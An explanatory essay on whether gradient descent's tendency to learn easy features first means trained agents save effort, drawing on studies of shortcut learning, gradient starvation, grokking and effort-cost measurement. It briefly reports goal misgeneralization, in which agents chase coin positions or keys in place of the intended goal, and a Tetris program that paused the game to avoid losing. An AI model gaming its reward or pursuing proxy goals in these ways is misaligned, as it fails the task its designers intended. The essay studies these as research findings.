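# Ease of learning in gradient descent and effort-saving behaviour in trained agents

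## Two claims about easy solutions

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of software behind today's chatbots, image classifiers and many robots. At each step, the network produces an output, and the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts all the adjustable numbers inside the network in the direction that would have reduced it. Over many such steps, a network learns some patterns almost at once and others only after a long time, if at all.

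The statement that neural networks take the easy way out can reasonably be read as either of two claims, which people often confuse. The learning-order claim is that gradient descent learns easier features before harder ones. The effort claim is that the trained agent will save effort by acting or computing less.

Whether one claim supports the other matters beyond machine-learning theory, because an AI system that saves effort sounds safer. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that lazy people are in one respect very safe to be around, but argues that developers could not make laziness robust in an extremely capable AI. Other writers on AI risk expect laziness to arise as a by-product of how training works.

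### How training works

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights usually start at random values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting them when the model makes mistakes.

To adjust anything, the training program needs the size of the mistake as a number. That number is the loss. For a classifier looking at a picture of a cow, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "cow". A network that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The optimiser, the part of the program that makes the corrections, then works out how the loss L would change if each weight w changed a little, and moves the weight a short way downhill:

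w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats this many times on different examples. The rule uses only the current slope, so a weight that helps slightly now will grow, even if another arrangement of weights would have worked better in the end. This is why the order in which a network learns things is worth studying.

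During training, the network acquires features, which are patterns in the input that it detects and uses. In an image network, the early layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and the deeper ones to faces or whole objects. A feature is easy to learn if the network acquires it in few training steps. How easy it is depends on the architecture (the layout of the network), dataset, loss and optimiser. Ease is a property of the training process, not of the finished network. It can matter even when it doesn't affect accuracy. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built image-recognition tasks in which several cues were equally good guides to the right answer, and the networks still came to rely on some cues more than others.

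An agent takes actions that change what it observes next, whereas a classifier only gives answers. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to its actions, and in a trained network the weights store that rule. In reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward, a number the agent receives as it acts, rather than the right action for each moment. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The return, written J, is the total reward over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Gradient descent can adjust the weights here too, except that the program increases the return instead of decreasing a loss. Developers of language models use both kinds of training, first on huge amounts of text and then, often, with rewards for good answers.

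After training, the developers deploy the system. In the simplest case the weights then stay fixed, and the policy may face situations that never occurred in training. It can fail in ways that no training score would have revealed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

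### A robot and two corridors

A hypothetical delivery robot starts every trip at the same junction in an office building. Its designers give it a reward of 1 for arriving with the parcel and 0 for everything else, with no penalty for extra steps or lateness.

Two corridors lead to the destination. One takes 50 steps, and a bright line on the floor marks the whole way. The other takes 10 steps and is behind one of two identical doors, while the other door leads to a dead end. Two signs hang at the junction. If they match, the short corridor is on the left, and if they differ, it is on the right. The robot can therefore identify the short corridor only by comparing the signs.

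Early in training, the robot has a slight tendency towards many different behaviours. It always arrives when it follows the line, but only about half the time when it picks a door, because its network cannot yet combine the signs. On average, the corrections therefore favour the line. Eventually the robot follows the line and collects the full reward on every trip. All trips then earn the same, so there is no difference in reward for training to act on.

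| Policy | Average return J | Steps per successful delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a door at random | 0.5 | 10 |
| Follow the bright line | 1 | 50 |
| Combine the two signs | 1 | 10 |

The learning-order claim is true of this robot, but the effort claim is false. The robot learned the easy solution first, and as a result it walks 40 unnecessary steps on every delivery.

Now suppose the decorators had painted the line in the short corridor instead. With the same training, the robot would have learned the 10-step route because of the paint, but a visitor might well have thought it was trying to save steps. A low step count alone is therefore poor evidence that anything in a robot's training or policy favours low step counts.

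If the designers meant the robot to read the signs, machine learning researchers would call the 50-step route it learned in the original building a shortcut, meaning a solution that scores well in training but is not the one the designers intended. The name is unfortunate because a shortcut may save effort, waste it, or make no difference. Designers usually discover a shortcut when it fails under new conditions. For example, if somebody lays a similar line to the canteen, the robot may start delivering parcels there.

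The robot is made up, but Langosco and colleagues trained a similar agent. In one set of mazes, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. In the test mazes, which reversed that ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

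The detour is wasted movement, and the most likely cause is ease of learning. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have settled on keys because it picks them up more often than it opens chests, which gives training more events to learn from, and because collecting keys was closely enough correlated with reward in the training mazes. More generally, they expect the stand-in goals that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended ones. This explanation is a hypothesis, but they observed the detour itself, which shows that a trained agent can do well by its reward in training and then use more effort than the task needs.

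### The language of least effort

People slide from one claim to the other partly because of the wording researchers have chosen. The clearest case is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought together failures from across the field. Their examples include image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass underneath, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan. They discuss why networks learn such things under the heading "Principle of Least Effort", and write in their conclusion that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem".

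The phrase "least effort" comes from linguistics, where it does refer to effort. George Kingsley Zipf, a linguist at Harvard, published *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* in 1949. In passages quoted in Dodds's (2024) lecture slides, *Data from our man Zipf*, he proposes that a person will strive to "minimize the total work that he must expend" on present and probable future problems together. This is a claim about how people behave, and applied literally to machines, it would be the effort claim.

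Geirhos and colleagues treat the linguistic principle as a related phenomenon rather than transferring it literally, and give small examples, such as speakers who say "plane" for "airplane" or merge the p and b of "cupboard" into one sound. They use it to make the point that how easy a form is to say depends on the anatomy of the speaker's mouth and throat and the language the speaker has already heard, as well as on word length. Anatomy corresponds to a network's architecture, and past experience to its training data. On their account, these two factors, together with the loss and the optimiser, determine which solutions a network learns readily. In their sentence about the easiest possible solution, they add that finding out which solutions are easy requires disentangling these four factors.

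Their own toy experiment shows how little the word has to do with exertion. They made 4,000 training images, each with a star or a moon on a blank canvas. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right, so that a network could tell the two apart by location just as well as by shape. They trained two networks with the same loss and the same optimiser:

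- A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, scored 100% on the training images. When the shapes could appear anywhere, it scored 51.0%, about what guessing would give. It had learned location.
- A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image and so cannot easily make use of location, scored 100% on both sets.

The easy solution was location for one network design and shape for the other. Both networks only labelled pictures, and either label took the same effort to produce.

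The word "always" is open to a reasonable objection. If the easiest solution simply means the one that training arrives at, the sentence is true by definition. It can be tested only if somebody measures ease separately, for instance by timing how quickly a network learns each feature when the other is absent. This objection applies to the claim about learning order. Geirhos and colleagues do not claim that trained agents save effort. Their example of a program that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose does look like idleness, but they present it as a loophole in a badly designed reward.

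Later authors used looser, or at least more colourful, language. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models pick up accidental cues from the examples in a prompt. They gave each model four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and added an irrelevant trigger, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one of the labels. Then they added the same trigger to test reviews that deserved the opposite label. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of GPT2-large, an early language model, fell from 63.46% to 22.01%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which shows that the model was following the trigger.

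The result is striking, but "lazy" is an odd word for it. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether a model that followed the trigger did less work than one that read the review. The result is also quite different from the learning-order claim, because the model picked up the cue from the prompt without any change to its weights. Two years later, *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cited the finding as evidence that language models act as lazy learners, "giving up deep thinking", and so treated a fall in accuracy as a refusal to make an effort.

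Geirhos and colleagues had offered a rule against this sort of reading, borrowed from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan. In 1903 he advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. They apply the rule to flattering descriptions, such as saying that a network understands a scene when it has only found a correlation. The rule also covers calling a network lazy, which is less flattering but goes just as far beyond the measurements.

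### The argument that joins the claims

Loose wording does not show that the effort claim is false, or even that it is unconnected to the learning-order claim. Someone could defend the connection with an argument, and in full it needs four premises:

P1. Training finds easily learned features first.

P2. The final policy uses what training found first.

P3. What is easy to learn is cheap to carry out.

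P4. A policy that was cheap in training will choose the cheap option in new situations.

Therefore, deployed agents are lazy, in the sense that they will give up some reward to spend less effort.

P1 is the claim about learning order. P2 extends it from early training to the end. A defender of P2 might point out that once a network has found a solution that works, the loss is already low and the remaining corrections are small. But a network could in principle find one solution early and replace it later.

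According to P3, a rule that is easy to learn is also easy to follow. This is appealing because a simple rule sounds like one that takes few operations to apply, and people tend to find that the things they learned quickly are also easy to do. But the premise needs to specify a unit of effort. A robot uses steps and battery charge, a language model uses tokens (the chunks of text it writes) and arithmetic operations, and a policy could use little of one resource and a lot of another.

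P4 concerns the agent's behaviour after training, and it makes a stronger claim about the agent. Up to this point, the policy has only happened to take little effort, as the robot's would have if the line had run down the short corridor. According to P4, the policy selects the low-effort option when it meets a choice that never came up in training, which is much closer to what people mean when they call a colleague lazy.

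The corridor robot satisfies P1 and P2 by construction and violates P3. One imaginary robot cannot refute P3 as a tendency, and a defender would probably claim only a tendency for each of the four premises. But the argument needs all four to hold at once. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about 41%. The conclusion could also be true of a particular agent for reasons unrelated to ease of learning. For example, designers could make the robot hurry by subtracting a little reward for every step.

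## What gradient descent learns first

P1, the premise that training finds easily learned features first, is the best supported of the four. For one simple kind of network, an exact formula gives the time needed to learn each feature. The evidence is more mixed for P2, the premise that the final policy uses what training found first. An early feature can block later ones, work alongside them or be replaced by them, and researchers can now partly predict which will happen.

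### A network simple enough to solve

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the formula for a linear network with two layers of weights. A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a second layer doesn't let it compute anything that one layer couldn't. The second layer does change how the network learns, because the two layers' weights are multiplied together and a small weight in one layer slows learning in the other.

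The training data can be split into modes, each consisting of a pattern in the inputs and the pattern in the outputs that accompanies it. A mode's strength, s, is how strongly the two patterns go together across the whole training set. In a table of living things and their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

For each mode, let a be the size of the weights leading into the middle of the network and b the size of those leading out. Their product, u = ab, is how strongly the network itself connects the two patterns, and it has learned the mode when u = s. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

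τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts passes through the training data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out small and equal, these combine into a single equation:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The right-hand side is close to zero when u is small and again when u is close to s. Learning therefore starts with a long plateau, speeds up, and levels off. The time needed to get from u₀ to u_f is

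t = (τ/2s) ln[u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f))]

If two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start at u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode reaches 90% of its full strength after (τ/8) ln 35,991, or about 1.3τ. The weak one takes (τ/2) ln 8,991, or about 4.6τ. When the strong mode reaches 90%, the weak one has reached only about 1.4% of its full strength, so a network that stopped training then would use one feature and almost none of the other.

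The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights, but in simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights also followed the formula closely. A nonlinear network did too on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that the match probably depends on the problem.

Neither the equation nor its solution contains a term for the amount of computation needed to run the network. The trained network multiplies every input by the same two weight matrices, so it uses as much arithmetic for the mode that took 1.3τ to learn as for the one that took 4.6τ.

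### Learning in stages

Most networks in use are not linear, but many also learn in stages. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a single explanation for this. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero but at least one direction still leads down. Training slows near a saddle, eventually moves down from it, and then often approaches another. At each saddle, a large network computes something a much smaller network could compute, as if it had one unit at first, then two, then three. On this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few units. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head (a component that selects which parts of the input to combine).

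The stages have different causes in different architectures. In linear networks they come from the data, as in the example above, where one mode is stronger than another. In simplified attention networks they come from random differences in the starting weights, which widen because a unit grows faster as it gets larger. In the simplest equation of this kind, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 at time 499, when a unit that started at 0.001 has reached only about 0.002.

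According to the theory, large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and a linear network whose modes are all equally strong learns everything at once after the first plateau. Zhang and colleagues fully analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks, though their simulations show similar stages in many deeper ones.

Changing the optimiser can reverse the order. Muon, a recent optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other language models, rescales each correction so that all its directions have equal size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version learns every mode of a linear network at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. A mode of strength s takes time proportional to the square root of s, so the mode of strength 4 would take twice as long as the mode of strength 1.

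They also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. When they later made the pixel and the digit disagree, the network trained with ordinary gradient descent more often classified images by the digit, while the one trained with Muon on the same data more often classified them by the pixel. This doesn't make Muon worse in general, because ordinary gradient descent did worse when the pixel was brighter. Muon also doesn't always learn in parallel. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, find that the noise from training on small batches brings back one-at-a-time learning.

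There is evidence that networks trained on realistic data learn in a similar order. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study training as it happens, cites findings that networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics, and that early in training, language models form a part that predicts each token from the previous one. It also offers an alternative explanation, that networks may first learn whatever is most common in the data, and simple patterns happen to be common.

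P1 is therefore a good description of ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights.

### When a network uses only the easiest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used geometry to measure a feature's ease separately from what the network ended up learning. Their simplest feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single straight cut separates the classes. In their complex features, the two classes alternate in slabs along the number line, so a feature with five slabs needs four cuts. Each feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

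In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 five-slab features. After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled one kind of feature at a time by giving each example the values from another example chosen at random. The networks' score for ranking the two classes fell to 0.5, which is chance, when the simple feature was scrambled, but stayed at a perfect 1.0 when all the slabs were. The networks had not used the slabs, and the result was the same with 249 of them. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

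Each image in a second dataset had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. The photographs were informative too, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, scored 95.4% when trained on photographs alone.

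In both of these datasets, the simple feature always predicted the right answer, so the networks lost nothing in training by relying on it. In a third experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the right answer only 95% of the time, and combined it with seven-slab features that were always right. Networks of six different sizes still relied on the noisy feature, and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. With the noisy feature removed, they scored 100%.

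This is strong evidence for an extreme bias, but the data was designed to reveal one. Features in real data are rarely so neatly separated, and counting straight cuts is only one way to define simplicity.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, asked how much of an advantage an easier feature needs. They separated predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right answer, from availability, which is how readily a network can extract the feature from its input. Earlier work had mixed the two.

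They generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9, and they varied the shortcut's up to 0.9. They then converted each number into a pattern spread over 100 inputs and added the two patterns together. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its pattern by a larger factor, which gave the network no new information about the answer.

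Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, because the shortcut carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and calculated how much more closely each one's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature. A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the best classifier's score, so zero means that the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does.

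When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 produced a clear bias when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In a version with pictures, the features were the colours of a circle and a square. Making the shortcut shape four times as large was enough for a standard image network to rely more on its colour, despite its lower predictivity.

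They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear network has no availability bias and that one with a common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, does. In the ReLU network, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. For a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 and a core feature with predictivity 0.9, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut should have more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The result mainly shows the direction of the bias. It gives little indication of how large the bias will be in practice, because the difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure.

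Networks showed the same bias when classifying photographs of birds against land or water. They relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the bird's class, and they classified the birds better when Hermann and colleagues removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) connects how quickly a network learns a shortcut with how much the shortcut matters afterwards. The paper uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which for a finite training set is a table with a row and a column for every example. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. Two photographs of ducks on a lake have a high entry if correcting the network's answer for one also corrects its answer for the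 other.

The eigenfunctions of this table are patterns of output across the examples that training corrects independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue κ that determines how fast training corrects it. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue reaches the same fractional reduction in error in a tenth of the time.

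Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network on data that falls into clusters, such as waterbirds over water (very common) and waterbirds over land (rare). Patterns that point towards the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight that the finished network gives to each direction is

w = πm / (V + πm²)

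where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average scatter within clusters. Suppose that m is 1, and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. With a scatter of 0.5, their weights are about 0.47 and 0.09. With a scatter of 0.001, both are close to 1. The common feature therefore keeps its advantage after training only if the examples within each cluster vary enough.

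This helps to explain why Lim and colleagues find a bias in linear networks although Hermann and colleagues proved that there is none. The earlier proof assumes very little scatter, which is unrealistic for photographs. The studies also differ because Lim and colleagues varied how common a feature was, while Hermann and colleagues varied how heavily they amplified it.

The test on real images used ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on the bird photographs and on pictures of celebrities. The labels the network was really using, worked out from its mistakes, fitted the fast directions of the kernel better than the correct labels did. The theory covers only linear networks, and the paper points out that moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. Learning something sooner and relying on it more in the end are therefore related but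 separate, so P2 needs its own evidence.

### When an early feature blocks later ones

A network can stop learning once its answers are right. With the usual loss for classifiers, the correction from each example is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With two classes, q starts at about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised q to 0.99, the correction is only a fiftieth of its initial size, so the network learns little about a second feature in the same example.

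The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features hindering the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network when two features differ in strength and training couples them.

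In the simplest demonstration, a network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network learned the line instead, even though the line passed very close to the points. Longer training did not bring back the curve, nor did several standard remedies, including weight decay and a different optimiser.

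A penalty on large outputs did help, because it stops the network from becoming so confident in its predictions that nothing is left to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured digits whose colour usually agreed with the label in training and usually disagreed with it in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, though they tuned it using the test conditions, so the gain is probably overstated. The network had learned shape in addition to colour, the feature it learned first. When shown only colour, with no digit, it still followed the colour.

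*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) provides the most direct test of P2. Its examples were strings of plus and minus ones. The core feature was the product of ten entries, which always gave the right label. The easy feature was the product of four others, which matched the label in a fraction p of the examples. Networks take much longer to learn such products as the number of entries grows, so ease here means training time.

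Suppose the network has learned the easy feature and is as confident in it as it should be. In the share p of examples where the feature is right, the remaining error is 1 − p. In the rest, it is p. The average is 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing, so the pull towards the core feature is weaker by a factor of

4p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 the factor is 0.36, and at 0.99 it is about 0.04. It reaches zero only when the easy feature is never wrong. An imperfect easy feature should therefore slow later learning without stopping it, as Qiu and colleagues observed. With unlimited new examples, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.99.

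The networks usually kept the easy feature after learning the core one. At high values of p, a separate group of units continued to compute it long afterwards, while at p of about 0.6 it gradually faded. In a second set of tasks, where the features had easier parts that led up to harder ones, the networks learned both features at the same time. Neither was clearly first, so P2 did not clearly apply.

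These results seem to conflict with the noisy experiment by Shah and colleagues. In that experiment the simple feature was wrong 5% of the time and the factor would be 0.19, yet the networks never used the slabs. The most likely reason is the limited training set, because a network can memorise exceptions in a limited set but not in an endless stream of new examples. The networks in that experiment scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples but only about 95% on new ones, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the better feature.

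In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make a similar point by comparing learning to compressing a file. For a small dataset, a simple rule plus a list of exceptions is a shorter description than a more complicated rule with fewer exceptions. As the dataset grows, the list gets longer, and at some point the more complicated rule gives the shorter description.

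### When a later solution takes over

Grokking is the clearest case of a network replacing what it learned first. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of calculations. The usual example is now addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each network is trained on some of the entries and has to fill in the others. It soon memorises all the training entries, but its answers to the others are no better than guesses. If training continues for long enough, it can learn to answer those correctly too.

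The training loss alone is a poor explanation for the switch, because it is already close to zero. In the usual set-up the main cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero:

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + βw)

Early in training, the slope of the loss, ∂L/∂w, is much larger than the decay term, βw. After the network has memorised the answers, the slope almost vanishes, and the decay term gradually moves the network towards solutions with smaller weights.

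Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe this as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that perform a particular computation. The network learns the memorising circuit quickly, but that circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples rises. The generalising circuit, which does the addition, takes longer to learn but needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical number of examples, it achieves the same loss with smaller weights and replaces the memorising circuit. The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked will return to memorising if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it ungrokking.

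They call the winning circuit more efficient, meaning that its weights are smaller. This term can also be confusing, because smaller weights don't reduce the amount of arithmetic the network does.

The amount of data has the largest effect on when a network switches from memorization to generalization, which is called grokking. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks in 384 configurations and fitted a formula to the delay before this switch. Doubling the data made grokking come about four times sooner. By the formula, doubling the weight decay makes it come about 1.6 times sooner, and doubling the network's width about 1.2 times sooner.

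Weight decay does not fully explain grokking, since *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it in networks that were trained without weight decay and whose weights kept growing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the arithmetic tasks where others had first found it. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss change with the overall size of the weights.

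Grokking counts against P2 as a general rule. It also shows that being easy to learn is different from being simple. The memorised table takes fewer training steps to learn, but few people would call a long list of separate answers simpler than a rule for addition.

P2 is therefore most reliable when the early feature is never wrong in training, as with the corridor robot's bright line, or when the training set is small enough for the network to memorise the exceptions. It is less reliable when the early feature leaves errors that only another feature can correct, or when something besides the loss, such as weight decay, keeps changing the network.

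### What the experiments measured

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, and the measurements concern which input features they rely on and how long training takes.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Number of straight cuts a feature needs | Accuracy and ranking of classes after scrambling a feature |
| Hermann and colleagues | Predictivity and availability | How closely decisions follow each feature |
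| Lim and colleagues | Cluster sizes, scatter and loss | Fit between labels and the kernel, and accuracy |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Penalty on large outputs | Accuracy when a misleading feature changes |
| Qiu and colleagues | Difficulty of the easy feature and its agreement with the label | Training time until the network learns the core feature |
| Kataria | Data, width, learning rate and weight decay | Training time until the network generalises |

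None of these is a count of the steps taken, energy used or tokens written by a finished network. Counting its arithmetic operations would not have helped either, because the architecture of an ordinary classifier fixes their number for each input. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained do the same multiplications whether their weights pick out the simple feature or the slabs. Such a classifier cannot save effort by using the easier feature rather than the harder one.

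## What it means for an agent to save effort

Unlike an ordinary classifier, an agent can do the same task with very different amounts of effort. A robot may take 10 steps or 50, and a language model may write one line or ten pages before it answers. To test whether trained agents save effort, researchers first have to decide what to count as effort.

### Four kinds of effort

The effort cost, written C, is what a policy spends while acting. It could mean any of these:

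- environment steps, the number of moves an agent makes in an episode
- physical energy, in joules or battery charge
- tokens, or tool calls, which are a language model's requests to run a program or a search
- arithmetic operations, the additions and multiplications inside the network

Time, energy, steps and computation often rise and fall together, but an agent can save any of them by using more of another. Sprinting across a building saves time but uses more energy. A robot that goes around a hill instead of over it may save energy but take more steps. A robot that doesn't plan its route saves computation but takes extra steps when it walks into a dead end.

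A language model that reasons less can cost more to run. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and compared costs on tasks that each model solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 calls per task, against 5.4 on the low setting, and cost 4.58 times as much. Each call processes the task's history again, so the cost of input tokens rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258, which outweighed the saving on reasoning.

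The choice of unit also matters to people who want to make AI lazy on purpose. In *Laziness in AI*, a LessWrong forum post, Henage (2022) suggested, as a safety measure, penalising an AI for hard work. In a comment on the post, Jon Garcia described two ways to do this: the AI could avoid goals that take a lot of energy to reach, or plans that take a lot of computation to find. These could lead to different behaviour, because a plan that takes little computation to find may take a lot of energy to carry out.

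### Economical and lazy policies

A policy is economical if it uses less effort than other policies with about the same return. This definition describes only the result of training, so a policy may be economical because something in training favoured low effort, or by luck.

It takes many trials to establish that two policies succeed about equally often. If one succeeds 95% of the time and the other 90%, an experimenter needs about 430 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 trials of each, the experimenter could easily conclude that a policy saves effort without losing performance when it actually fails more often.

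A lazy policy gives up return to lower its effort cost. More exactly, it behaves as if it were maximising

J − λC

where J is the return and λ, the price of effort, is the amount of return that the policy will give up to save one unit of effort. For an agent that is indifferent to effort, λ is zero.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each success. It can use a careful method that succeeds 95% of the time or a hasty one that takes 10 fewer steps and succeeds 90% of the time. If it chooses the hasty method, then

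0.90 − λ(C − 10) ≥ 0.95 − λC

so 10λ is at least 0.05, and the price of effort is at least 0.005 per step. If the robot refuses to let its success rate fall to 0.85 for the same saving, the price is at most 0.01 per step. It should then accept a fall to 0.92, which gives up only 0.003 per step. If it refuses that too, no single value of λ fits its choices, and the formula is a poor description of the robot.

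The table adds a roundabout method and some step counts, and shows the value of J − λC at three prices of effort.

| Method | Success rate | Steps | λ = 0 | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Roundabout | 0.95 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Hasty | 0.90 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

An agent indifferent to effort has no reason to prefer the careful method to the roundabout one. With an effort penalty λ of 0.002 per step, an agent prefers the careful method, and at 0.01 it prefers the hasty one. Even a tiny penalty would break the tie between the careful and roundabout methods without any loss of return, so economical behaviour alone is compatible with a λ of zero or slightly above zero.

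The amount of return an agent will give up to save effort can differ for each kind of effort. It might give up some return to save steps but none to save energy. The amount also depends on what the designers include in the return. If they subtract a little reward for every step, then saving steps raises J, and an agent that does so is only pursuing its reward.

The words "as if" limit the definition to behaviour, so a lazy agent in this sense needn't feel tired or dislike anything. In psychology, Westbrook and Braver (2015) similarly argue in *Cognitive effort* for defining mental effort through the decisions people make about it.

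### The cost-variation test

An experimenter can test whether effort influences an agent's choices by offering two options with the same reward and chance of success, changing how much effort one of them takes, and seeing whether the agent chooses differently.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two charging docks, one 10 steps to its left and the other 20 steps to its right, and it always goes left. It may do so because the left dock is nearer, because it has a habit of turning left, or because it is drawn to the dock's colour. To test this, an experimenter blocks the direct path with furniture, so that the left dock is 30 steps away. If the robot switches to the right dock, the extra distance probably caused the change. If it still goes left, distance didn't determine its choice. The experimenter should repeat the test with the docks swapped and with several path lengths, in case the robot was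 reacting to the furniture.

To measure λ, the experimenter also has to vary the return. A common way to model the choices is

P(choose the cheaper option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(λΔC − ΔJ)))

where ΔC is the effort saved, ΔJ is the return given up, and k is how sharply the agent distinguishes between good and bad offers. The probability is one half when ΔJ = λΔC. If an agent accepts a loss of 0.07 half the time in order to save 10 steps, its price of effort is 0.007 per step. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) applies this method to language models, fitting a logistic curve to their decisions and finding the payment they accept half the time. The price there is for inconvenience to the user, not for the model's own effort, but the calculation would be the same.

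An agent's choice is harder to interpret when it stays the same as costs change than when it shifts, because the agent may not know the costs. In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) gave language models travel-planning tasks that several sequences of tools could complete. They set the price of each basic tool at random between 15 and 25, which is a good way to separate cost from an option's other features. However, they also told the models to minimise the total cost, so the results measure skill at finding low-cost sequences, not an unprompted tendency to save.

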